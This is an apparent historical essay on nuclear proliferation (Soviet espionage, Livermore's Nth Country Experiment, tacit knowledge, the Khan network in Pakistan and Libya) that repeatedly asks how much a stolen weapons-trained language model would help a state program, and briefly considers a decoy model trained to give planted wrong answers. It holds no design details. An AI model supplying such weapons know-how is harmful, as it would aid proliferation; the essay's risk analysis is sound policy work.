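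The formula in the first section suggests that the stolen papers could have saved time even if the supply of plutonium set the date of the bomb. Suppose the plutonium would have been ready in mid-1949 whether or not Moscow had the American design. The design papers then saved only the extra time that Soviet designers would have needed after that date. If the designers would have discovered the problem with plutonium late and solved implosion in 1951, the papers saved about two years. If they would have finished by mid-1949 on their own, the design papers saved nothing, and any gain came from papers about reactors and plutonium production. The estimates by Dean and Holloway do not separate these possibilities.

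### Britain had Fuchs in person

Britain offers a comparison because it drew on Los Alamos through scientists who had worked there, rather than through stolen documents. One of them, Fuchs, returned in 1946 to a senior post at Britain's nuclear research center. That same year, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from further American information. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952.

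Dennis finds that the Soviet Union and Britain both had trouble copying the American plutonium bomb. Soviet engineers had to reinvent American processes and practices. British engineers worried that the weapon might arm itself by accident, and ended up with a slightly different design. In Dennis's view, the practical skill of Los Alamos did not transfer to either country, and each developed it again for itself.

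Counting from the decision to build, the Soviet Union took four years with the stolen papers, while Britain took almost six with Fuchs himself. This does not show that papers are worth more than people, because Stalin gave the bomb priority over nearly everything else, on a scale that Britain could not match. Britain also lost Fuchs before the end, when he confessed in January 1950 and went to prison. But the comparison does suggest that having an expert who can answer questions is not enough to make a program fast, which is relevant to the claim that a model would be worth more than documents because it can answer questions too.

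### If Kurchatov had had a model

Any account of what a language model would have added in 1945 is speculative, and it has to ignore the fact that no computer then could have run one. Suppose Moscow had obtained a model trained on all the records of the Manhattan Project.

A stolen model would have helped most clearly by answering questions quickly. In April 1945 Moscow cabled its New York station to praise a report from Fuchs and ask follow-up questions, which a courier would have had to carry to him. That November, Soviet agents questioned the Danish physicist Niels Bohr directly. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* credits this operation with obtaining the missing information for the bomb. That claim is hard to accept because Fuchs had already handed over a detailed description of the weapon, but the attempt shows that Kurchatov's team still had questions after receiving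 the papers.

A model could have been most useful when the plutonium reactor failed. By then Fuchs was in England and could no longer look things up at Los Alamos. If the model had been trained on American plant records, it might have suggested causes that the Soviet engineers had not considered. That could have saved weeks or months on the part of the program that was delaying the rest. But the Soviet reactor ran on Soviet materials and equipment, so some of its faults may have had no American precedent.

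A model might also have helped more people than the documents did. Hundreds of engineers could have asked it questions without seeing the stolen papers, and Kurchatov could have attributed its answers to the other group his colleagues already believed existed. But Beria probably wouldn't have allowed this. He restricted access to the papers to protect his sources, and a machine that answered anyone's questions about the American bomb would have been harder to keep secret.

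Kurchatov's best scientists would have gained little from explanations. Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had worked out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction before Germany invaded in June 1941, and two other Soviet physicists had discovered in 1940 that uranium can split spontaneously. Carnegie Quarterly quotes Holloway's judgment that the Soviets could make good use of the intelligence because they were already so advanced.

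The stolen papers were probably a better source than a model would have been for copying a particular weapon, because Khariton's team needed exact details to compare with its own results. A model also could not have found uranium in Germany, built the plants or produced the plutonium that the physicists needed to measure.

### The fear of planted information

The MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941, but the government did nothing with it. According to Holloway, this was because the German army was advancing on the city and Beria thought the information from his British spies was too good to be true. A Soviet intelligence officer later wrote that Beria believed the enemy was trying to draw the country into "huge expenditures of resources and effort on work which had no future". Stalin ordered a small research project only in September 1942, after other information had arrived about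 German work on a bomb. He made it a crash program after Hiroshima showed that the bomb was not an invention of British intelligence.

Doubt about the stolen information continued to create extra work once the program was under way. Peierls writes that Khariton's team checked everything in Fuchs's description because it could not be sure the description was reliable. Schweber and Wellerstein describe parallel teams, built around German scientists, that tested whether the stolen information was valid. It also helped Moscow that Fuchs and Hall had independently sent the same warning about plutonium.

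Honest information could mislead too. In 1948 Fuchs passed on ideas for a hydrogen bomb from a conference held at Los Alamos two years earlier. He reported the Americans' thinking accurately, but the Americans were wrong. Soviet leaders set up two groups to study the subject and gave the material only to the one under Zeldovich. The other group, under Igor Tamm, checked the Zeldovich group's calculations and concluded that the design would not work. Tamm's group then made the breakthrough when one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, proposed a different design, which the Soviets tested in 1953.

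Someone who stole a nuclear-trained model would have the same worry, and it would be harder to resolve. An owner who expected a theft could let the thief take a decoy trained to answer well on most subjects and wrongly on a few that matter. The thief could not find the planted errors by inspecting the weights, and they would look much like a genuine model's ordinary mistakes.

Some of the Soviet checks would still work on a stolen model. A program with good physicists could compare the model's answers with its own calculations and experiments, as Kurchatov did with the stolen papers. The agreement between Fuchs and Hall would be harder to reproduce, because asking the same model twice, even in different words, gives two answers from one source, and a planted error could appear in both. The thief would need a second, independent source, and original documents would be among the best.

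## Two Livermore cases: a design without secrets and failed tests with them

Two episodes at Lawrence Livermore, one of the three laboratories behind Chandler, come close to testing how useful secret weapon documents are. In the 1960s, three young physicists there designed a bomb without using any such documents. In 1953, the laboratory's designers could read what Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. Taken at face value, the documents were neither necessary nor sufficient, though both episodes were more complicated than that.

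### A bomb design from the open literature

By the spring of 1964, four countries had tested nuclear weapons and China was about to. American officials worried that an unknown number of others would follow, which they called the Nth country problem. Livermore set up the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether such a country could design a weapon from public sources. Records published by the National Security Archive show that the laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and expected them to need a year. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The design took about three person-years of work, and the experiment ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test".

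The physicists had to design a weapon that would produce a "militarily significant" explosion and that a small country could build in small numbers to strengthen its position abroad. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid all contact with secret information. They still held security clearances, because any weapon design they produced would be classified from the moment they created it.

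They could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing. James Frank, the veteran Livermore designer who edited the final report, said this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". An expert who winces at a bad idea tells a newcomer something that may not be in any document. Someone with a nuclear-trained model could ask it whether an idea was a dead end. If the model had learned the answer and gave it correctly, it would supply the kind of hint that Livermore took care to withhold.

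The physicists had some help, however. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how they wrote up any test they wanted to run and sent it through an intermediary to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and returned it. A real Nth country would have had to run the experiment itself. The physicists also listed possible security leaks they had come across at the laboratory and in the open literature, but government reviewers have blacked out the details.

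The team chose the harder of the two types of bomb the United States used in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem. The physicists thought they could have finished the simpler type much sooner. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, remarked that this was a logical choice for a scientist but a government might care more about quick results. A country in a hurry may therefore need less than three person-years of design work.

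Dobson recalled decades later that, after the last briefing, Frank told the physicists their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. According to the summary of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober 2003), the experiment showed that postdocs with "no nuclear knowledge" could design a working atom bomb. This is overstated, since all three had doctorates in physics. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. He said the laboratory selected its physicists strictly and its postdocs even more strictly, and that these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

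The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts even that the design would have worked as the physicists predicted. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) points out that Livermore's reviewers got different numbers when they checked the design with the laboratory's own simulation programs, which the physicists had not been able to use. The reviewers called confidence in the expected size of the explosion "unwarranted". Wellerstein suspects that the explosion would have been a few kilotons at most, well short of Hiroshima. In 2012, the best evidence of success he could find was Dobson's memory of Frank's remark.

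The records now include Frank's introduction to the official briefings, in which he called the experiment a success, and a State Department notice describing the design as "workable". These are better evidence than a recollection from decades later, but they don't include the calculations behind their conclusions, and most of the technical review remains secret.

Wellerstein thinks the hardest part of designing a weapon since the Manhattan Project has been gaining confidence that it will work as expected. Secret documents would have helped the three physicists most with this, because test records and the laboratory's programs could have shown them how far off their predictions were. They didn't need to steal the basic idea because they could work it out from what they found in the library.

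The most valuable fact, that an atomic bomb works, had been public for almost twenty years. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Groves's 1945 testimony that the big secret was "that the thing went off", and that the world's scientists had learned more from this than they could have from anything else. The physicists also had a large literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors published since the war.

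Nobody built the weapon, and designing it would have been a small part of the cost. In the project's report, C. R. Henry estimated that the plants to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, including fuel and salaries for several hundred people. He called plutonium production "the major expense" of the whole undertaking. If the plants employed 300 people, the entire design effort would equal about one percent of one year's work there. The country would also have needed explosives plants and workshops, which the physicists assumed it had.

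For a state with physicists this good, stolen papers would replace at most about three person-years of work on a first design and remove some of the doubt left at the end. The state could also finish sooner without stealing anything by assigning more people. Public AI models can help with the library work, which further lowers the value of a stolen design.

Frank told his audiences that after the war many people had believed in a secret "that could be transmitted to another country on a few pieces of paper". Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people would think it much harder to transfer knowledge and understanding. Livermore had learned something similar when it was new.

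### Two failures with the files open

Livermore opened in September 1952 as the country's second weapons laboratory, with 32-year-old Herbert York as director. About forty people from Berkeley, half of them postdoctoral physicists, formed the core of the early staff. According to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), only a small minority of the new staff had direct experience of designing nuclear weapons. Those with the right clearances could read Los Alamos's diagrams and data, but tension between the laboratories made it harder to get help in person. Livermore could also use fissile material from the national stock. It had nearly everything a document thief could hope for and mainly lacked people who had done the work before.

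The laboratory fired its first device on March 31, 1953, on top of a 300-foot tower in Nevada. Ramos (2020), in *Oops, Livermore fizzles*, writes that the designers wanted an explosion equal to one or two thousand tons of TNT and got about 80 tons. Before the test, a safety official had asked how large the explosion could be, and an engineer had said up to 30,000 tons, nearly 400 times the actual result. A gap that wide suggests the team could not rely much on its predictions, even though a safety estimate should err on the high side.

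Much of the tower was still standing afterwards. MacKenzie recounts that Livermore staff tried to pull it down with a jeep, but photographers from Los Alamos had already taken pictures of it. The second test, on April 11, also failed. A history published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory repeats a legend that the staff had put this device on a shorter tower to make sure nothing would be left.

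A third failure followed in April 1954, when the laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test produced about a tenth of the expected yield. Livermore's first successful test came in March 1955, 30 months after the laboratory opened. Los Alamos had started work in the spring of 1943 and tested its first bomb about 27 months later, in July 1945, without any earlier program's files to read.

This comparison understates the value of the files, because Livermore was not trying to build what they described. York and his colleagues wanted a "new ideas" laboratory, and the first two devices used an unusual material in the hope of making bombs smaller. Ramos, who read about three dozen documents from the time, says one big problem was a lack of data on how that material behaved under extreme conditions. Nobody had made those measurements, so Los Alamos's papers could not supply them. Physicists at RAND had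 to do extensive calculations to fill the gap, a problem that had already perplexed Richard Feynman during the Manhattan Project.

MacKenzie accepts that Livermore failed partly because it chose not to copy Los Alamos. He also reports that the first tests by foreign weapons programs all seem to have succeeded, which is evidence against the view that experience is essential. Two of those programs, the Soviet and the British, had started from a proven American design. Their record suggests that a newcomer can get a first bomb right if it is cautious and willing to spend years preparing.

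Lack of experience could still have hurt Livermore when it chose what to test. The proposal came from Edward Teller, one of the laboratory's founders, and Ramos writes that York thought it as good as any other idea. More experienced designers might have rejected it or waited for better data. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, said the failures proved that Livermore lacked the expertise it needed, but he had opposed its creation. Teller also had experience from working at Los Alamos during the war, although mostly on the theory of the hydrogen bomb.

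Dennis attributes the failed tests to both the new designs and the missing skill, but the record does not show how much each contributed. The episode is weak evidence that stolen documents would be of little value to a state that wants a crude first weapon, because such a state can stay close to what the documents describe. It is more relevant to an existing nuclear power that hopes to use another country's archive to design something new.

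A model trained on Los Alamos's files might have helped Livermore a little, though it would not have supplied the missing data. If someone had written down Feynman's difficulty, a designer who asked about the material could have learned of it without knowing which report to look for. The model might also have given a confident prediction based on more ordinary designs, which could have made matters worse.

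### The argument that skill can't be stolen

MacKenzie's book reprints a 1995 article he wrote with Graham Spinardi, a colleague at the University of Edinburgh. The article is the best-known argument that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi wanted to show that the weapons could, in a sense, be "uninvented". If the essential skill exists only in people, it will disappear when the last designers die without training successors, even if every document survives.

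They start with what each view predicts. If explicit knowledge were enough, anyone with fissile material, textbook physics and detailed instructions could make a basic weapon without much difficulty, and copying an existing one would be easy. If tacit knowledge matters, a new program has to create it again, with no reason to expect this to be easier than the first time, and even a deliberate copy may differ from the original.

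MacKenzie and Spinardi begin with Los Alamos, where building the bomb took far more work than physicists had expected. The physicist Eugene Wigner told Teller not to bother joining, since making a bomb would be easy once the material was available. A 1942 staffing plan had places for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at the laboratory, but much of it came from engineering work that the physicists had not foreseen. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi, concluded that technological skill had turned out to be as important as nuclear physics.

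This does not prove that the missing knowledge was tacit, because the physicists might have lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit this possibility, but they think the history suggests that the knowledge was tacit.

Their most direct evidence comes from interviews with weapon designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers' simulation programs had between 100,000 and a million lines of code and ran on some of the fastest computers in the world. Even so, one designer said the programs explained 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. The designers thought a prediction was pretty good if the test result came within 25 percent of it. Where the programs fell short, they relied on their judgment about which results to trust and which approximations were safe.

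Judgment took years to acquire. A new designer with a good physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, and eighty at the peak around 1976. Another designer had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but found the subject "too dynamic".

Production also depended on judgment. Parts often arrived with small nicks and scratches, and discarding or fully testing every one would have cost too much, so the plants asked the designers which defects mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each type of weapon. According to one account quoted in the article, documentation was never exact enough to guarantee that a plant could make the same thing twice, and workers learned to make up for what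 it left out.

MacKenzie and Spinardi found that every later nuclear weapons program they could date took longer than the Manhattan Project. France needed about five years and China roughly nine. The trouble that Soviet and British engineers had in copying the American bomb fits the prediction about copies. Iraq is the closest there is to a test of whether a country can solve the problem by buying what it needs. From the mid-1970s it searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought specialized equipment from companies in several Western countries. It still had no weapon when the Gulf War ended the effort in 1991. A shortage of skilled people had held it back, but so had Israel's bombing of its reactor in 1981, which forced the program onto the slower route of enriching uranium.

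The dates are the weakest part of the case because each country had to produce fissile material as well as design a weapon. If the material took longer, the total time doesn't show how hard the design was. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognize this and decline to estimate how long the design alone would take.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews also have limits. Most of the designers had spent their careers on advanced weapons with very small margins for error, but one source told them that the physics of larger, simpler weapons is "quite forgiving". The designers also had a motive to emphasize judgment gained from tests, because it strengthened the case for continuing nuclear testing when Congress and the president were considering a permanent end to it. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the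 computer specialists, who might have been expected to.

The hydrogen bomb fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's theory less well. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb did so faster than the Americans had. They conclude that tacit knowledge may matter more for the first bomb than for later weapons. But they also told newspaper readers that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude first device reasonably quickly, and that South Africa had to some extent done so.

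The Nth Country Experiment and the designers' testimony conflict less than they seem to. The three physicists designed, on paper, a type of bomb that had already worked, while the professional designers were describing how they made advanced weapons they could be sure of. A program that wants a reliable arsenal needs much more experience than one that will accept a crude weapon and a real chance of failure.

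### How much of a delay?

Dennis uses the same evidence to reach a milder conclusion, that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a program without stopping it. One reason is that recruits already have practical skill in neighboring fields such as metallurgy, explosives and experimental physics. Many of the American physicists who built the first bomb had learned electronics as boys by building radios. Dennis expects that a state with money, time, a civil nuclear power program and a firm decision to build weapons will be hard to stop, and gives North Korea as his example.

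MacKenzie and Spinardi largely agree, since they compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a program. The length of the delay is still disputed, and there is no clear historical figure for it. Dennis considers the delay useful because it gives other governments time for diplomacy and economic pressure. A stolen model that shortened the learning period would leave them less time, even if the program would eventually have succeeded without the model.

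The sociologist Benjamin Sims emphasizes how such knowledge passes between people. On this view, whether newcomers can work with more knowledgeable people matters more than how much any one designer knows. The laboratories' habits support this. MacKenzie describes younger designers taking their simulations and their readings of test results to senior colleagues for review. One designer, who had seen colleagues in tears over the reaction to their proposals, estimated that perhaps one in twenty proposals reached a full test.

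States that built weapons have usually relied on contact of this kind, but they seldom hired foreign bomb designers. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) finds that they almost always used their own scientists and sent some abroad for training early in the program. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne, a US national laboratory, and at least one later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. They mostly studied peaceful nuclear technology. A stolen model would be worth much more than documents if talking to it could replace even part of that training.

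### What an archive could teach a model

Carrigan quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into explicit form. Those two possibilities have very different consequences for a language model. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, the sociologist Harry Collins counts as explicit whatever people can communicate through "strings", such as a line of writing. By that standard, everything a language model reads is explicit, but this does not settle what the model can do once it has read enough.

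Some know-how stays tacit only because nobody has written it down. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers lost a significant number of centrifuges before they traced the trouble to a small habit of the technicians who assembled the machines. Finding the cause took trial and error and probably weeks, but once the engineers knew it, they could have passed it on in a sentence.

A model can learn details like this from an archive if someone eventually wrote them down. Failure reports, maintenance logs and complaints from the production plants may contain thousands. A thief with the documents would have the same details but would need to find the right one. A model could help by connecting a symptom with a cause that the archive records under another heading. But training can also lose a detail that appears in a single memo, whereas a search tool running on the stolen documents would return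 the memo. For this kind of knowledge, documents with a good search tool should do at least as well as a nuclear-trained model.

A model is more likely to give a thief judgment drawn from many cases than anything else that documents lack. A designer learns what to trust by comparing many predictions with many results, and a model also learns from large numbers of examples. The designer who gave up on the textbook had tried to state this knowledge directly, but a model can learn it without anyone stating it, as long as the examples contain the pattern.

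In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Tacit knowledge in this sense is not the same as practical skill, so the argument does not show that a model could judge a weapon design. But it weakens the claim that a model trained on text can contain only what the text states outright.

The archive may hold too little data for the purpose. The record of US nuclear tests covers many explosions, but few by the standards of machine learning. The tests also varied widely, and only some were designed to check the physics in the simulation programs. As one designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi, a test mostly gives the sum of everything that happened in a very short time. Several explanations can fit that sum, and one that works for the tests on record could be badly wrong for the next design.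 More data from the same tests would not always remove the ambiguity, for a model or a person.

Written records also leave out much of what experts decide. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how scientists build knowledge with how language models gather data. One example is a group of gravitational-wave physicists who chose to ignore a fringe paper. Such decisions often leave little trace in print. A weapons archive probably contains far more pages on ideas the laboratory tested than on ideas a senior designer dismissed in conversation, although a newcomer could learn as much from the dismissals.

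A further danger of getting judgment from a machine is that inexperienced users may trust it too much. One veteran told MacKenzie and Spinardi that designers came to trust their computer programs more during the three-year pause in US nuclear testing that began in 1958. He added that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". A beginner state with a stolen model would start without any veterans.

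Reading does not teach manual skill. Mackenzie and Spinardi compare such skill to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain. They expect that someone with extensive book knowledge of science would fail at first if they tried a delicate experiment from written instructions, and would learn slowly, if at all. Weapon plants have depended on machinists whose skill the best automatic tools did not fully replace, and on workers who could judge some finished surfaces by eye better than any instrument could.

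A model could explain what a good result looks like or suggest why an attempt went wrong, which might save a learner some failures. But neither a model nor a document can practice for the learner, so the advantage of stealing a model is that the learner can ask it questions while practicing. Experiments have begun to measure how much that helps in other kinds of laboratory work.

Machines may do more than language models to reduce the need for such skill, as they did for copying DNA. But MacKenzie and Spinardi note that buying specialized equipment can attract attention, and Iraq still needed people who knew how to use what it had bought.

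The last kind of knowledge, organizational routine, belongs to a group. No one at Los Alamos or Livermore could have produced a weapon alone, and much of the knowledge at the laboratories consisted of knowing who checked whose work, which plant to call about a defect and when a worry was serious enough to stop production. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats a weapons complex as a large system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. Countries can let such a system fall apart when they give up their weapons, and they have to assemble one to acquire them.

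An archive would document a laboratory's routines in organization charts, review procedures and records of how past disputes ended, and a model trained on it could probably write a sensible plan for a new laboratory. But the plan would not supply staff who trust one another or managers who listen to bad news. Even with its Los Alamos veterans, the British program needed more than 1,000 people for its weapons work alone.

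A capable model might do some of the routines' work. It could review a junior designer's calculations or give a first opinion on whether a scratched part is safe to use, at any hour and without delay. This would be especially useful to a small secret program, because every expert it recruits is another person who might talk. But Livermore's designers could give those opinions because test results had corrected them for years, and a thief's program would have no comparable way to find out when its model was wrong.

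## Pakistan and Libya: weapon designs passed between states

Pakistan and Libya seem to have received the same Chinese weapon design, about twenty years apart. Pakistan got it as a gift in the early 1980s and went on to build nuclear weapons. Libya bought a copy from a Pakistani smuggling network in late 2001 or early 2002, then surrendered it two years later without having seriously studied it. Pakistan had more help than the design alone, since it also received uranium and advice, but the contrast still shows how much a design's value depends on who receives it.

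### China's gift to Pakistan

The main witness to China's gift to Pakistan is A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory. Khan had learned about enrichment while working in the European industry, and a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of nuclear espionage in 1983, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes*, by Smith and Warrick, describes an account of the transfer that Khan later wrote. According to that account, a Pakistani military plane left the Chinese city of Urumqi in 1982 with five steel boxes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. It also carried the blueprint of a simple weapon that China had already tested.

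Khan is a poor witness. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan* notes that he told reporters the newspaper's story was a "pack of lies", although it rested largely on a statement the newspaper had verified as his. China denies the transfer. Officials from three US administrations asked Beijing about its nuclear help to Pakistan and got denials and equivocation (National Security Archive, 2004).

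*China's dirty nuke nexus with Pak revealed* (Jha, 2009) reports that Khan's notes trace the transfer to a secret deal that Mao Zedong and Pakistan's prime minister made in 1976. Other evidence supports the core of Khan's story. CIA records published in *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) mention a conditional Chinese commitment in the same year. A US intelligence estimate of January 1983 raised the possibility that China had supplied a "fairly comprehensive package of proven nuclear weapon design information".

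The papers that Libya surrendered included some text in Chinese. *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) reports that notes among them suggest Chinese specialists continued to advise Pakistani scientists for several years. If so, the Pakistanis could ask questions of people from the country that had built and tested the weapon.

### What the gift saved

Dennis judges that the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's bomb program, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to make a bomb. The dates are consistent with this. In July 1982, US intelligence expected Pakistan to be able to accumulate five to ten uranium weapons by the end of 1986, but Burr writes that it barely had one in 1987, five or six years after the gift, and no truly deliverable one until 1995.

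The history of the uranium also seems to support Dennis at first. *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (Milan, 2017) quotes a passage from a history of the program by Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who worked on nuclear policy and interviewed many of the program's scientists and officers. According to the passage, which draws on A. Q. Khan's accounts, Pakistan kept the Chinese uranium in storage until 1985, when it could enrich its own and wanted to return the loan. China told Pakistan to keep the uranium, in thanks for its help with centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. A. Q. Khan's laboratory then made parts for two weapons from it.

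Pakistan therefore had a tested design and enough uranium for two bombs for at least three years, and apparently built neither. The uranium was on loan, however, which weakens this as evidence. It may also have been insurance. In June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, and Pakistan's leaders feared an attack on their own enrichment plant. That September an earthquake wrecked 4,000 of the plant's centrifuges, according to Arms Control Today's *South Asia's Distinctive Arms Race*. If Pakistan had lost the plant, it might still have been able to build a bomb with the Chinese uranium. The formula in the first section does not include the value of insurance that a program never has to use.

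The design may also have saved little time because producing the uranium took longer than developing the device. Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons laboratory competed with A. Q. Khan's, carried out its first "cold test", which tries out a device without its fissile material, in 1983 (Rajiv 2014, reviewing Feroz Khan's *Eating Grass*). That was about two years before Pakistan had its own weapons-grade uranium. If the device was nearly ready by then, a better design could not have brought the first weapon forward by much. But the device may not have been nearly ready, since the commission held 24 cold tests of different designs between 1983 and 1995.

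The opposing view is that a proven design saves testing and reduces risk. Smith and Warrick report that the Chinese package "significantly speeded" Pakistan's effort, a judgment that follows Khan's account. Albright (2008) writes in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* that Pakistan developed its own smaller, lighter warheads from the Chinese design. Pakistan did not announce a nuclear test until May 1998, so for about eleven years it relied on weapons it had never publicly tested. Knowing that an earlier version had exploded in China would have made this less risky. Avoiding a test also had diplomatic value in the 1980s, when Washington wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and was reluctant to punish it.

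Pakistan may not have gone without a full test for that long. The Nuclear Museum says that China exploded a Pakistani bomb at its own test site in May 1990. In Feroz Khan's book, Samar Mubarakmand, a leading scientist at Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, rejects this and says the Chinese gave only "limited technical help", and only when Pakistan asked for it. Arms Control Today's reviewer warns that Mubarakmand is not always reliable, and Mubarakmand had reason to play down foreign help in a program he had helped lead. If China did conduct the test, much of Pakistan's confidence in its bomb came from a full test, which neither papers nor a model could provide.

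Dennis is probably right about the date of the first weapon, but the tested design may have helped Pakistan more by giving it a reason to trust an untested arsenal than by letting it build one sooner.

### What Libya bought

In December 2003, Libya announced that it was giving up a secret nuclear weapons program. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, spent almost five years reconstructing what the country had done. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes two decades of purchases that produced no enriched uranium.

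A foreign expert helped Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge from the early 1980s until 1992, but they never got one to work. In January 1984, A. Q. Khan met a senior Libyan official, explained what making nuclear material would require, and offered to sell centrifuge technology. The official thought the technology needed more resources and skill than Libya had, and the government turned the offer down.

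Libya came back to Khan in 1989. By January 1991 it had received some drawings and components, but its leaders felt the information was not worth what they had paid. A committee of scientists began to evaluate the drawings, and then a United Nations embargo stopped the deal in 1992. Much of the equipment stayed in a warehouse in Dubai.

Libya restarted its program in 1995. By then, Khan was selling through a network of middlemen and workshops in several countries. In 1997 the network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. Libya reported its first successful test of a single centrifuge in October 2000. It then ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. Large quantities of parts began to arrive in December 2002, but none were rotating parts. In October 2003, Western intelligence agencies intercepted another shipment of parts bound for Libya.

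The network had also supplied the weapon design, which Libya handed to IAEA inspectors in two white plastic bags from an Islamabad tailor's shop. Warrick and Slevin describe a jumble of drawings and manufacturing instructions, some professionally printed and some handwritten, many of them "copies of copies of copies". One expert who reviewed them said they were the kind used on a factory floor. They contained most of the information needed to assemble a bomb, but a few key parts were missing. Some investigators suspected the network was holding these back until Libya paid more. Others thought the whole package was a free extra for a customer buying centrifuges.

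Libyan scientists told inspectors that they had not seriously studied the papers and did not know anything was missing. A US official suggested they might have been waiting for the rest of the program to catch up, which would have been sensible because Libya had no fissile material and no missile able to carry the weapon. The IAEA visited military research institutes, workshops and universities, and concluded that Libya lacked the capabilities to design or manufacture weapon components.

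In February 1985 the CIA had already listed poor leadership, a lack of coherent planning and a shortage of trained people among the Libyan program's "serious deficiencies", and thought a weapon within ten years highly unlikely. Libya still had no weapon in January 2004, when the United States flew the weapon design to Washington and removed the centrifuge equipment. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) reports that nearly all of the equipment in Libya's past nuclear activities had come from abroad.

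### Copies on a few disks

The network also stored information on computers. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized the files of three of its members, the engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco. Albright reports that the encrypted files held more than 1,000 megabytes of information, including designs for smaller and more sophisticated weapons than the one in Libya. A thousand megabytes is less than a hundredth of the size of a 70-billion-parameter model and could be copied over an ordinary office network in under two minutes.

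Nobody could be sure how many copies existed. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the designs. Crail writes in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that an electronic design also reportedly turned up on the network's computers in Bangkok and several other cities. Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its weapon designs.

In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the files destroyed to keep them from terrorists. About a year later, federal prosecutors found copies in their own archive, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Après l’entrée en force des jugements Tinner* (2013). The government kept them until the Tinners' convictions became final, then destroyed them with IAEA representatives present. The Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case*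 (2011) states that other files were permanently lost, so copying did not guarantee that a particular document would survive.

The IAEA said it was seriously concerned that much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, "enabling easier use and dissemination". A thief who copies a model's weights gains the same advantage, but documents could already spread this way in 2004.

Documents are easier to censor than models, however. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* explains that, while the Tinner case was still open, Swiss officials replaced the sensitive sections of the 58 pages with filler text so that prosecutors could use the rest. Nobody can remove information from a model's weights so cleanly. A government that recovered a stolen model would also have more trouble working out which secrets had leaked than one that recovered stolen documents.

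### A model in Tripoli

If Libya had also obtained a model trained on another country's weapons archive, the model's ability to translate would have helped little. The main weapon papers were in English, and only a few supporting ones contained Chinese. A public model could translate those today, so translation adds nothing to the value of a stolen model.

A nuclear-trained model might have been better at finding gaps. Libya had also bought two boxes of microfiche on other nuclear plants, and IAEA inspectors noticed that the most sensitive parts were missing. The numbering on the boxes suggested that there had been more of them. A model trained on complete sets of weapon documents could probably have been used to find similar omissions in the bomb papers. Filling them would have been harder, because details from one country's design might not fit another's, and Libya had nobody who could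 tell a sound suggestion from an invented one.

The model might have been most useful to the officials making the purchases. Libya's leaders already suspected in 1991 that they had overpaid. If the model had listed what was missing, they could have demanded the rest or refused to pay. But someone would first have had to give the model the papers, which Libya's scientists had barely looked at.

A model could also have explained how the technology worked and what it would take to build it. Libya received such an explanation from A. Q. Khan in 1984 and responded by dropping the idea. Better advice might have discouraged it again by showing how many more trained people and working factories it needed. Knowing about these shortages can help a government waste less money, but it can also help the government start fixing them.

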